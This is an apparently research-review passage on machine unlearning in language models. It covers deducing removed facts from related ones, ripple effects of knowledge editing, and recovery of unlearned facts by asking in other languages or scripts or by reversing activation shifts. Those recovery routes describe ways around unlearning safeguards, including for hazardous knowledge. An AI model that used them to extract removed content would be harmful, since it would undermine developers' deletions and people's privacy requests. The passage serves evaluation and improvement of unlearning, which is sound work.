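They calculated the unlearning score once from the target fact alone and once from the whole set of related facts. The gap between the two scores shows how much a direct test overestimates the unlearning. They tried four variants of each of five unlearning methods on both models, which makes 40 comparisons. Counting related facts lowered the score by at least 20% in 33 of them and by more than 30% in 27.

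The overestimate is real, but it is smaller than the headline figures when unlearning clearly removes the target. Many of the largest drops come from cases where the unlearning barely worked. One score fell from 0.027 to 0.007, a 74% drop that makes no practical difference. In the 12 cases where the direct score was above 0.6, the drop ranged from 2% to 31%, with a median of 15%. In ten of those 12, the model also changed its answers to more than a fifth of the questions about neighbouring facts, so some of the clues may have disappeared only because the unlearning was destructive.

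Some of the remaining knowledge also restated the removed fact rather than offering a clue to it. After one model had apparently forgotten that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers F.C., the judge recovered the fact from the model's answer that he worked at Wanderers F.C. This looks more like residual knowledge than reconstruction, and a developer could deal with it by adding paraphrases to the forget set. Wei and colleagues don't separate such cases from inferences, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the leak comes from reasoning.

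### Checking the judge against people

This test depends on the judge's ratings, so Wei and colleagues compared them with human ratings. They took 50 targets and randomly hid some of the related facts for each, to vary the strength of the evidence. The judge rated each case three times, and three PhD students rated the same cases under the same instructions. The judge's average ratings correlated strongly with the students'. The researchers also read the judge's explanations for 50 sets of facts and found no case where it had relied on outside knowledge.

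Some disagreements between the judge and the human raters came from oversights. People often missed connections in lists of 50 to 100 facts, and the judge sometimes missed chains with several steps. In one case, the target itself was among 47 listed facts. The judge found it and gave a 5, but the human rating was 0 because the raters had overlooked it.

In another case, the target was that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina. The human rating was 4, based on a chain in which Mooresville is in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County is in the town of Pineville, and Pineville is in Iredell County. A county can't be inside a town, but raters had to accept everything the unlearned model had confirmed. So a high rating means that the model's answers support the target if they are all accepted as true. Someone trying to find out where Mooresville is might well reject that chain. The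 judge considered a different chain and gave a 1.

The test may also understate how often a removed fact can be deduced, because the search can only find links between entries in YAGO3-10, and a determined person might think of better questions than the researchers did. When Wei and colleagues excluded answers in which the model was less confident, fewer clues qualified and the unlearning looked more successful.

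### Removing the supporting facts too

If ordinary methods miss the supporting facts, a developer can look for them and add them to the forget set. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called DUMIC to do this. Several of the researchers also worked on the YAGO3-10 study. In one of the paper's examples, the fact to be forgotten is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings in the Harry Potter books. Removing it from a model may leave the supporting fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

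DUMIC first searches for such paths inside the model. It prompts the original model for facts about Ron, then for facts about everyone mentioned in the answer, and so on until it reaches Ginny. The answers omit some of the facts stored in the model, so DUMIC also uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to look for names in the model's intermediate activations. Adding this step increased the share of targets with at least one usable path from 76% to 93% on Google's Gemma4-31B, and from 91% to 96% on Qwen3.5-27B.

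Next, another model checks whether the facts on each path support the target, since facts can link two characters without implying it. DUMIC also drops facts for which the original model's confidence is low.

The last step is to choose which facts to remove along with the target. A path no longer works once one of its facts is gone, so DUMIC looks for a minimum cut, the set of facts that breaks every path and in which the model has the lowest total confidence. If the model were 95% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 80% confident that he is Ginny's, and there were no other paths, DUMIC would choose the fact about Ginny. The developer then applies an ordinary unlearning method to the target and the chosen facts together.

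Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 target facts per model, choosing those with the most supporting paths in a graph they built from the seven novels. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus all the supporting facts DUMIC found, and the targets plus only the facts in the cut.

Their effectiveness score has the same name as the one in the YAGO3-10 study but is calculated differently. A supporting path scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the weakest fact on the path. Each cell of the table gives this score as a percentage, followed by the percentage of questions about nearby but unrelated facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

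| Model and method | Targets only | All supporting facts | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GA | 79.9 / 88.5 | 96.3 / 70.7 | 92.6 / 74.5 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain training | 55.5 / 94.8 | 94.7 / 61.3 | 88.3 / 89.1 |
| Gemma, GA | 55.2 / 88.8 | 100 / 0 | 69.0 / 90.5 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain training | 38.7 / 92.6 | 99.9 / 19.6 | 58.3 / 84.4 |

Removing every supporting fact can severely damage the model. Gemma's perfect score with GA means little, because the model no longer gave its original answer to any of the nearby questions and scored zero on Big-Bench Hard. The cut avoided this collapse, and for all five unlearning methods on both models, it broke more paths than removing the targets alone. But it left many paths working on Gemma, probably in part because the search found only about half as many usable paths as the graph of the novels contains.

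The figures for the targets alone are surprisingly high on Qwen. Wang and colleagues say this kind of unlearning gives "only an illusion of forgetting", yet with GA it had already broken most of the supporting paths. One likely reason is that the targets were 100 well-connected facts about the same characters, so many of them probably supported one another. Removing a single fact would not have this advantage.

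Part of the cut's advantage comes from giving the unlearning method more examples to train on, rather than from choosing the right facts. Its forget set for Qwen had 236 examples, compared with 100 for the targets alone. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 236 examples in both sets, the cut still did better with every method, but its advantage shrank by between a third and three quarters. For NPO without retain training, it fell from 13.2 points to 3.3. The cut also changed the model's answers to a further 3 to 11 percent of the nearby questions.

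The results also got worse as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the effectiveness score averaged over the five methods fell from 99% with 50 targets to 92% with 100 and 73% with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the supporting paths for the added targets. A company handling thousands of deletion requests would face the same problem on a much larger scale.

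### Keeping the neighbours instead

Dahal and colleagues take almost the opposite approach with NEDS, which trains the model to keep related facts. It did very well on multi-hop questions, but those only test whether the model produces the answer. If the related facts include the ones that imply the removed fact, a person can still collect them from the model and make the deduction.

Their test set, GONE, was not built to detect this. The facts it uses to measure what the model has kept must have no connection to the removed answer within three links and must involve a different kind of relation. For example, if the target is that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, a suitable fact might be that he was born in Germany. This is a sensible way to check that unlearning has not damaged the model's other knowledge about Einstein, but it leaves out the difficult facts, which are harmless in themselves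 but help to prove the target.

GONE includes the simplest deduction, reversing a fact. For example, if Camila's husband is Xavier, then Xavier's wife is Camila. After unlearning with NEDS, Mistral-7B scored zero on direct questions but kept 69% of its original score on reversed ones.

### Do harmless facts have to go, and who decides?

A developer can't make a fact impossible to deduce without removing some of the harmless facts that imply it. If the fact can be deduced in several ways that have no facts in common, the developer has to remove at least one fact from each.

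This argument applies only if the goal is to keep the fact secret. A developer who only wants to match a model trained on just the retained data can keep every harmless fact.

The argument is also less strict where the evidence consists of clues. Even all the clues together don't prove the target fact, and removing one only makes it less certain. Wei and colleagues allow for this by letting the developer set a limit on how inferable the target may remain. That limit would presumably be much lower for a person's medical history than for the location of a township.

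Changing the model also can't remove what the person asking already knows. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Most people know roughly where craters come from, so removing that general fact from the model would achieve little. Dahal and colleagues found that everyday associations, such as what an object is for, were also harder to unlearn than facts from Wikidata. The fact that Mount Fuji has a crater could be removed instead, but anyone can see the crater in a photograph. If all the supporting facts are easy to find elsewhere, removing them makes the model less useful and doesn't stop people from deducing the unlearned fact.

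Where removal does make sense, the published scores understate how much other knowledge is lost. For 100 targets, the minimum cut added 136 supporting facts to the forget set on Qwen and 132 on Gemma. Removing all the supporting facts DUMIC had found would have added more than 500 on either model. Wang and colleagues exclude supporting facts from their measure of damage, and Wu and colleagues exclude the facts in the best-covered minimal set. That is reasonable for judging how precise a method is, but users still lose access to facts such as who Ginny's father is.

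The people affected have no say in which facts are removed in any of these studies. Wu and colleagues generate minimal sets by picking supporting facts at random, and their recall score gives equal credit for removing the fact about Camila's marriage or the one about Wyatt's father. DUMIC selects facts using the model's confidence, which is a poor measure of a fact's value. A model is often less confident in a fact because few pages mention it, and users may have trouble finding such a fact elsewhere.

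Camila's marriage is partly her own information, and she may be willing to have the model forget it. The identity of Wyatt's father concerns two other people, who have asked for nothing and may want the model to keep it. So it would be reasonable to let Camila choose among the facts about herself, and to remove facts about others only if they agree or there is no alternative. For hazardous knowledge, specialists who know what else each supporting fact is used for should choose. A developer could build these judgements into DUMIC without changing how it works, because a minimum cut can use any set of weights. People could set the weights instead of basing them on the model's confidence, and give a higher weight to facts they would rather keep, such as the identity of Wyatt's father, and a lower one to Camila's marriage.

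## What do studies of edited facts show about connected facts?

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained model without retraining it. Developers mostly want it for correcting mistakes and updating outdated facts. Like unlearning, it affects more than the fact itself. If an edit changes the footballer Lionel Messi's club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model should also change its answers about which league he plays in and which country he lives in. Researchers call these further changes the ripple effect of the edit.

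Edits make a useful comparison because each has a new answer that researchers can check. When an unlearned model can't name the league Messi plays in, it may have lost the fact, failed to combine two facts or suffered general damage. An edited model should name one particular league, and a damaged model is unlikely to give that answer by chance.

### A new sibling for Prince

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits from Wikidata facts. It contains 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract says 5,000. Half are real facts recently added to the database, and half are false. The researchers illustrate their six criteria with a false edit that gives the musician Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe.

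| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince. |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's. |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe. |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, include Carminowe. |
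| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling. |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before. |

Preservation and relation specificity check for damage, and the other four check whether the change has spread.

Even this small edit leaves some doubt about what should follow from it. Full siblings share a mother, so if Prince and Carminowe have different mothers, then one of their mothers has to change too, or the two are half-siblings. In the illustration, Prince's mother stays the same, but one of the logical rules that Cohen and colleagues describe for building the tests would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother as well.

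The researchers tested three methods that change the weights. ROME alters one layer so that the model's internal signal for a subject leads to the new answer, and MEMIT extends this to many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to turn ordinary training updates into narrower ones. The researchers counted an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly, and a test question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit. A failure therefore means the edit did not spread properly, since the model already knew the connected facts.

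Average accuracy over the six criteria was between 38% and 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, but accuracy on logical generalization varied widely. With ROME on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit.

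The much simpler method of leaving the model's weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", did best. On the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, it beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. With the same method, GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% on the three parts of the benchmark.

Prompting doesn't always outperform editing the model's weights, however. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *RIPPLECOT* that prompting scored only 26.1% on RippleEdits with GPT-J, while ROME scored 48.4% and MEMIT 50.2%. Cohen and colleagues had left GPT-J out of their prompt test because too few of its edits were usable. With Vicuna-7B, a model trained for conversation, prompting again did better, scoring 82.0% against 68.7% for ROME. The advantage probably depends on how well a model uses the information in its prompt.

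The drawback of this approach for unlearning is that the old fact stays in the weights, so the model can use it again as soon as someone removes the sentence from the prompt.

### Longer chains

*MQuAKE* (2023), the source of the facts in *Breaking Chains* and much of *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tests edits with questions that take two to four steps. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. The usual scoring is generous, because each case includes three wordings of the question and the model passes if it gets any of them right.

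Weight edits still do badly on MQuAKE's false edits. With GPT-J, Zhao and colleagues list 18.1% accuracy for ROME and 12.3% for MEMIT, compared with 67.2% for the plain "Imagine that" prompt. Their own method adds worked examples to the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer. This raised Vicuna's accuracy from 20.6% with the plain prompt to 87.3%. Just telling Vicuna to think step by step didn't help, with accuracy at 20.0%. But the examples came from MQuAKE itself, so the model had seen how such questions work, and the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

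Part of the trouble with weight edits is where in the model they store the new fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain. To answer which country the world's tallest building is in, the model has to identify the building first and then use the edited fact. If the edit instead makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, the model needs the edited fact for the first step.

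The researchers used ROME to place each edit in the fifth layer of GPT-J and instructed the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. It answered 28.3% of two-step questions correctly when the edited fact was the first step, but only 3.9% when it was the second. Their explanation, which Biran and colleagues also gave for unedited models, is that by the time the model has worked out the bridge entity, it has already passed the layer with the fact it needs next. Placing the edit in layer 20 raised accuracy to 10.0% when the edited fact was the second step, even though accuracy on direct questions about that fact fell from 79.7% to 28.1%. When the edited fact was the first step, accuracy fell to 3.3%.

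Copying the edit into six layers raised accuracy to 39.8% when the edited fact came second, and the model still got 23.3% right when it came first. But on a separate test of facts that should have stayed the same, the share for which the model still preferred the true answer fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

Shah and colleagues' account of unlearning lacked this kind of intervention. The result supports their general idea that a fact's position in the network affects which questions the model can use it to answer. It would also give reason to doubt methods such as RMU that change only a few neighbouring layers. But He and colleagues studied facts that they had inserted at a known place. A fact learned in ordinary training may be spread over many layers, and their experiment can't show how much of it would survive if unlearning changed only one of them.

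### Edits that the model skips

Some editing methods keep the new facts in a separate list. The model splits a question into steps, and at each step the system searches the list for an edit that applies. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how these methods can fail even when the right edit is on the list.

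Suppose an edit in the list changes who the president of the United States is, and someone asks where the First Lady was born. The model may start by looking up who the First Lady is. The search can miss the edit because it's about the president and doesn't closely match that question, so the model answers from its old knowledge. Liu and colleagues call this edit skipping. It can also happen when the model breaks a question into steps that are too small. In another of their examples, the edit places Los Angeles in Asia, but the model looks up which state the city is in and never uses the edit.

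Their remedy, IRAKE, searches the list of edits before splitting the question and uses the most relevant edit to guide the split. With Llama-3-8B and one case at a time, it answered 65.3% of MQuAKE questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for the best earlier list-based method they tested and about 13% for ROME and MEMIT. Without the guidance from edits, IRAKE's accuracy fell to 43.4%. Only 46.3% of its answers followed the expected chain of facts exactly, so it reached some correct answers another way.

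Edit skipping could also defeat MUNCH, Choi and colleagues' filter, which checks a question step by step. If the removed fact is who the president is, but the filter checks who the First Lady is, the unlearned model may still assign that answer a fairly high probability, and the filter would let the question through.

Liu and colleagues used a cleaned set of 2,002 cases. In the 3,000-case version, 998 cases conflict with others, because one case's edit makes another's expected answer wrong. Low scores from tests that apply all the edits together may therefore partly reflect errors in the benchmark. But ROME and MEMIT, which edit weights, also did badly on the cleaned set with one case at a time, so the conflicts don't explain their poor results.

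### Why edits reach some facts and miss others

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that an edit spreads to facts that the model stores in similar weights, whether or not the facts are logically connected. They measure how similarly two facts are stored by comparing their gradients. A fact's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows how a tiny increase in that weight would raise or lower the probability of the right answer. Two facts have similar gradients if the weight changes that make one answer more probable also make the other more probable.

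If gₓ and gᵧ are the gradients of facts x and y, and the vertical bars stand for the length of a gradient, then:

GradSim(x, y) = (gₓ · gᵧ) ÷ (|gₓ| |gᵧ|)

The similarity is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A small step of size η along gₓ changes the probability of y's answer by about η(gₓ · gᵧ), so if y is a logical consequence of x but their similarity is zero, that probability would hardly change. ROME and MEMIT make larger changes of a different kind, and experiments would have to test whether the similarity predicts their effects.

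Qin and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with questions from RippleEdits. For questions whose answers should change, the correlation between gradient similarity and success reached 0.85. The results form two clusters, which the researchers attribute to some edits working and others failing. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect whether an edit worked rather than how far it spread. The researchers also say they have not shown that gradient similarity causes the spread.

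In one example of failure, an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, and the models then also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so the edit made "Syria" more likely for both. A model might also answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic" when asked what language he speaks.

The evidence is less clear for facts that an edit should leave unchanged, where Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly edits disturbed a model's predictions on other facts, including facts from unrelated subjects. Across three models and five editing methods, gradient similarity had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.69 with the size of the disturbance. A simpler measure, the similarity of the model's activations for the two facts at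 a single layer, reached 0.70 to 0.92. The researchers chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of disturbances, which tends to make correlations higher than for randomly chosen pairs. Still, activation similarity seems to predict side effects better than gradient similarity does.

Newer editing methods update more of the connected facts, but still miss many logical consequences. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 839 edits from RippleEdits. Direct edits worked 93–99% of the time. Logical consequences followed in 51–63% of cases with earlier methods and 66–72% with the paper's own method, which plans the changes to connected facts together and limits the effect on facts that should stay the same. These figures are all higher than they would otherwise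 be, because the researchers gave each method a set of connected facts to edit along with the main one. On GPT-J, five earlier methods disturbed an average of 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the original RippleEdits scoring leaves out failed edits, so methods are scored on different sets of questions. In the paper's tests, between 18 and 99 of 100 edits qualified for scoring. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every requested edit.

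### How unlearning spreads to nearby topics

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measures how unlearning itself spreads to related topics. The researchers took 584 topics from the biology questions in WMDP and found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each. A language model then wrote over 350,000 multiple-choice questions from those articles. The researchers compared Llama-3-8B before and after eight unlearning methods, including RMU.

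With all eight methods, accuracy fell most on topics near the target, and with nearly all of them it recovered as topics became more distant. How far unlearning spreads seems to depend more on the method than on the model. The curve of accuracy against distance differed between methods, but RMU produced almost the same curve on a second model, and another method did so on three others.

The models also did much better on the closest neighbouring topics than on the original WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. That is plausible, but the two sets of questions differ in more than wording. The new questions ask for general encyclopedia facts, many of which a developer would want to keep. C is also the correct answer to 44% of them, so a model that always chose C would beat the 25% expected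 from random guessing. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks.

RippleBench measures closeness in meaning, so it can't show whether unlearning reaches the facts that imply the target. *PrivUn* (2026) comes closer to testing this, using personal data. As the forget set grew, the share of data that attackers could recover changed in much the same way for the forgotten data and for associated data outside the forget set. The effect of unlearning did not spread along explicit relationships such as social ties. The researchers attribute the spread to shared representations inside the model, an explanation similar to the one for edits.

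It also fits the results of Wu and colleagues, whose attempts to unlearn one family relation mostly damaged other relations but often left the target deducible.

### Consequences and premises

Editing and unlearning nevertheless require different changes to connected facts. An edit must also update the facts that follow from it. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the founder of Paisley Park Records must have that sibling too, and there is only one correct way to update the answer. Deep unlearning must remove enough premises that the target fact can no longer be deduced, and there is often more than one way to do this. For example, it could remove either Camila's marriage or the identity of Wyatt's father. A method could update every consequence of an edit correctly and still not help choose which of these premises to remove.

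The contrast isn't absolute, because an edit can also contradict the premises of the old answer, as the example of Prince's mother shows. But a fact that an edit should preserve can be a problem when the goal is to hide a related fact. For example, an edited model should still be able to name Wyatt's father, but that same fact may leak that Wyatt is Camila's child when someone wants to hide it.

Editing is meant to replace an old answer with a new one, so a model can fail an editing test without giving the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after edits with ROME. It gave the old answer to only 20.5% of them, said something like "unknown" to 45%, and gave another wrong answer or unrelated text to the rest. Only the 20.5% would be failures for someone who just wanted the old answer removed. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the sample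 may include questions whose answers should have stayed the same, where the old answer would not have counted as an error. Even so, the old fact comes back far less often than low scores on RippleEdits suggest.

The replacement fact may also help to stop the model from giving the old answer. After a successful edit, "Inter Miami" competes with "Paris Saint-Germain" whenever a question leads to Messi's team. Unlearning that only lowers the probability of the old answer adds no replacement, so the model may still give the old answer if it is still the most probable one.

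## Does asking in another language bring the answer back?

Nearly all the experiments described so far were in English. But someone could ask the model that unlearned Stephen King "¿Quién escribió *El resplandor*?" (Spanish for "Who wrote *The Shining*?"). Like the English question, this one takes one reasoning step and gives the model no new information, so a correct answer would suggest that the knowledge is still in the weights.

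Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They translated TOFU's questions and answers about invented authors into 174 combinations of language and script, a collection they call the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor. The combinations range from Spanish and Russian to Wolof and Kamba, and 101 of them have little text available for training models. The researchers taught each of three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) about the authors in one of 27 languages at a time, made it unlearn 20 of the authors in the same language, and then tested it in the others.

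They also varied the language of the question and the language of the answer separately. Teaching a fact raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 on average when both the question and the answer were in the language of teaching. The increase was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when the answer was in that language too. So the models could often use a fact when asked in another language, but had trouble expressing it in that language.

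In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in written answers. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about the TOFU authors in English and asked about them in German. Telling the model to answer in English instead of German raised its score by 61 points on a 100-point scale.

### How much access remains

To allow for lucky guesses, Skow and colleagues trained a retain-only model for comparison with each taught model. They define residual access, R, as

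R = (pᵤ − p\*) ÷ (pₜ − p\*)

Each p is the probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. pₜ is for the taught model before unlearning, pᵤ is for the unlearned model, and p\* is for the retain-only model. R is 1 if unlearning changed nothing and 0 if the unlearned model matches the retain-only one. Removal is 1 − R, usually written as a percentage.

For example, suppose the taught model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 when asked in Russian, and the retain-only model gives it 0.10. Teaching therefore added 0.40. If the unlearned model gives the answer 0.22, then R = (0.22 − 0.10) ÷ 0.40 = 0.30, and removal is 70%.

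If the unlearned model's probability falls to 0.06, R is −0.10 and removal is 110%. The model now gives the right answer less probability than a model that was never taught it, which is over-suppression. The aim is to match the retain-only model, so removal above 100% isn't better forgetting. It may mean that the model has learned to avoid the answer or has been damaged more generally.

Skow and colleagues tested RMU, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and GradDiff (GA with added training on the retain set).

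| | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the language of unlearning | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal, question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal, question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

The first row is close to 100% by design, because the researchers stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of the access in the language of unlearning. This makes the comparison between methods fair, since no method can score better in other languages just by running longer.

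RMU removed all access to the facts in the language used for unlearning, but more than a third of access remained when both the question and the answer were in another language. GradDiff's removal averaged 110.5% across languages but was below 90% in nearly three in ten of them. The average is high because GradDiff over-suppressed the facts in some languages, which offsets the access that remained in others.

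These are percentages of what teaching had added, which was often very little. If teaching raised the probability of an answer in Kamba by 0.05, a residual of 75% is less than 0.04, and few people asking in Kamba would get the right answer. But sometimes the most access remained in widely spoken languages. Russian had the most access left in 27 of the 70 RMU models that Skow and colleagues compared, more than any other language, and English came second with ten.

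### Hindi in two scripts

Hindi has its own script, Devanagari, but people also write it in Latin letters. Skow and colleagues used this to change the form of a question without changing its language or wording. One question, for example, was about the main genre of the invented author Kalkidan Abera. They used questions in Latin letters to make the model unlearn, and kept the answers in Devanagari throughout.

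The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was written in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was written in Devanagari.

The example is typical. Across 16 runs with two models, unlearning suppressed the answer far more when the test questions used the same script as the forget set. The difference was equivalent to a factor of about 420 in the answer's probability for SimNPO and about 3,900 for RMU. It also appeared in reverse, when the researchers unlearned in Devanagari and asked in Latin letters.

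A Hindi speaker would read the two versions as the same sentence, but the model receives almost entirely different characters. The answer was the same text in both cases, so the model could still produce it. Unlearning had mostly broken the link from one written form of the question to the answer.

### Is forgetting confined to one language?

Two other studies seem to disagree about how far unlearning spreads between languages. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) conclude that unlearning is "largely language-specific". They taught the multilingual model Aya-Expanse 8B about the TOFU authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn two of those authors in one language at a time.

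Xiang and colleagues report that unlearning in one language can greatly lower a model's scores in another. In their most striking result, they taught Qwen2.5-7B about a set of authors in Turkish only. On the same questions about the authors to be unlearned, the model then scored 99 out of 100 in Turkish and 11 in English. Unlearning in English still cut its Turkish score by 55 points.

The results are closer to each other than these conclusions suggest. After Farashah and colleagues made a model unlearn in English, the probability of correct answers in Russian fell to 38% of its earlier value. After unlearning in Russian, the probability in English fell to 20% of its earlier value. These are large drops for unlearning described as "language-specific". In one experiment, Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen in all five of their languages. Unlearning in one language then cut the score by an average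 of 87 points in that language but only 20 in the others.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the researchers taught the facts. The best evidence comes from Skow and colleagues, who tried teaching in one language and in several, using the same three model families, method and measure. When they taught in a single language, unlearning with SimNPO in that language removed 81.8% of the access in others, as the table above shows. When they taught in six languages, unlearning in one removed only about 18% of the access in the other five, on average. The two experiments cover different languages, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

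Xiang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The table shows scores on the forget set before and after unlearning in English. The Qwen figures are averages over five forget sets, and the Gemma figures come from single runs.

| Model and languages of teaching | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English only | 14 → 10 | 11 → 4 | 15 → 6 | 10 → 6 |
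| Qwen2.5-7B, all five | 100 → 92 | 95 → 50 | 97 → 78 | 92 → 43 |
| Gemma2-9B, English only | 12 → 8 | 86 → 13 | 47 → 7 | 31 → 2 |
| Gemma2-9B, all five | 90 → 79 | 97 → 27 | 97 → 58 | 82 → 6 |

Across the four languages, Gemma lost 83% of its score when it had learned the facts only in English, and 54% when it had learned them in all five languages. Qwen lost 48% and 32%, respectively. A model that learned a fact only in English relies on that learning to answer in Russian, so unlearning the fact in English affects its answers in both languages. If it also learned the fact in Russian, it has a second way to reach the answer.

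The choice of languages matters too. In the Qwen model taught in all five, unlearning in one language cut the score by an average of 37 points in another language with the same script (English, German and Turkish all use Latin letters) and 12 points in one with a different script. Only 8 of the 90 language pairs that Farashah and colleagues tested share a script, compared with 6 of 20 here, so their average drop would be smaller even if everything else were equal. But their results for English and Russian show that script can't be the whole explanation. They found that similar grammar predicted how far unlearning spread better than similar sounds did, but the correlation was at most 0.40, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

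The studies also use different measures. Xiang and colleagues had the models write answers and used another model to check whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Farashah and colleagues compared probabilities, which can fall a long way while the correct answer remains the most likely one. Their ratios also fall when unlearning damages the model. In one example, they asked which award an invented author had received. After unlearning in English, the model still named the right award when asked in French, but after unlearning in French, it repeated a garbled version of the author's name. Some of the spread they measured may be damage of this kind.

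For a real unlearning request, this suggests that unlearning in one language works worst for facts that a model has read in many languages. Stephen King would be harder to unlearn this way than a private person who appears in one English article. However, all these researchers taught their models the facts in a short round of extra training, and Xiang and colleagues point out that unlearning may work differently on facts from a model's original training.

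Farashah and colleagues also tried to remove national stereotypes, and in that case unlearning in English spread to all ten languages. They used multiple-choice questions and trained the model to choose "Unknown" over the stereotype. This teaches a new response, which the model may have applied in every language. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether removing a fact spreads in the same way.

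### Undoing the unlearning inside the model

Xiang and colleagues investigated why unlearning spreads unevenly by comparing the activations of the taught and unlearned models on the same questions. The activations were very similar in the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later layers, where the model prepares its answer in a particular language. The researchers suggest that the languages share an underlying representation of the facts, which unlearning leaves largely intact. They call this only a suggestive trend, because similar activations don't prove that a model is using the same facts.

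Their next experiment is stronger evidence. They estimated the average direction in which unlearning shifts a model's activations, using only English questions about authors outside the forget set. Reversing that shift in the unlearned model restored up to about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The reversal restored some knowledge in all five languages, and random shifts of the same size restored much less.

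The direction came from questions about other people, so it can't have supplied the missing facts, which must still have been in the weights. The percentages are upper limits because the researchers tuned the strength of the shift on the forget set itself. Applying the shift also requires control over the model's internal activations, which is possible with an openly released model but not through an ordinary chatbot.

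### Facts that survive unlearning in eight languages

Unlearning in many languages may still remove a fact from some and leave it in others. Average scores for each language can hide this. If a model fails half the questions in German and half in Russian, it may have lost the same facts in both, or it may still give every fact in one language or the other.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, therefore follow individual facts across languages. For a pair of languages, they take the facts in the forget set that the model fails to give in the first language, and calculate the share that it can still give in the second:

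persistence = (facts failed in the first language but answered in the second) ÷ (facts failed in the first language)

If a model fails questions about 30 facts in German but still answers 6 of them correctly in Russian, the persistence is 6/30, or 0.20. The Knowledge Persistence Score averages this fraction over all the second languages.

The researchers invented 200 people with 19 facts each and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct these facts in eight languages. They then used NPO to make the model unlearn some of the facts in all eight languages. They also tested the model in Afrikaans and Spanish, which they had not used for teaching or unlearning.

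| Share of facts unlearned | Score over the eight languages | Score over Afrikaans and Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Even after unlearning in eight languages, a model that failed to give a fact in one of them could often give it in another. When the researchers unlearned 3% of the facts, the model could still give, on average, more than a third of the facts it failed to give in one language when asked in another.

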